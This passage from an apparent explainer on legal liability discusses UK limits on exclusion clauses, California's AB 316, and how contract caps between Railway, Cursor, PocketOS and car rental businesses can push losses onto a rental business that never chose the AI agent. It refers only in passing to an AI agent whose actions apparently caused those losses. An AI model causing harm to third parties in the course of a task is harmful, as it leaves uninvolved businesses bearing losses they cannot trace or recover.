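The law limits some of these clauses. In the United Kingdom, a company can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms. AB 316 doesn't ban liability caps, so a California company that can't blame the agent's autonomy may still be able to rely on a cap in its contract.

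A contract between a vendor and its customer normally can't take away an outsider's rights. The car rental businesses hadn't agreed to Railway's or Cursor's terms, but they had their own contracts with PocketOS, which might also cap what PocketOS owes them. Each company in the chain can limit what it owes the next, so most of the loss may fall on a rental business that never chose the agent and has no access to its log.
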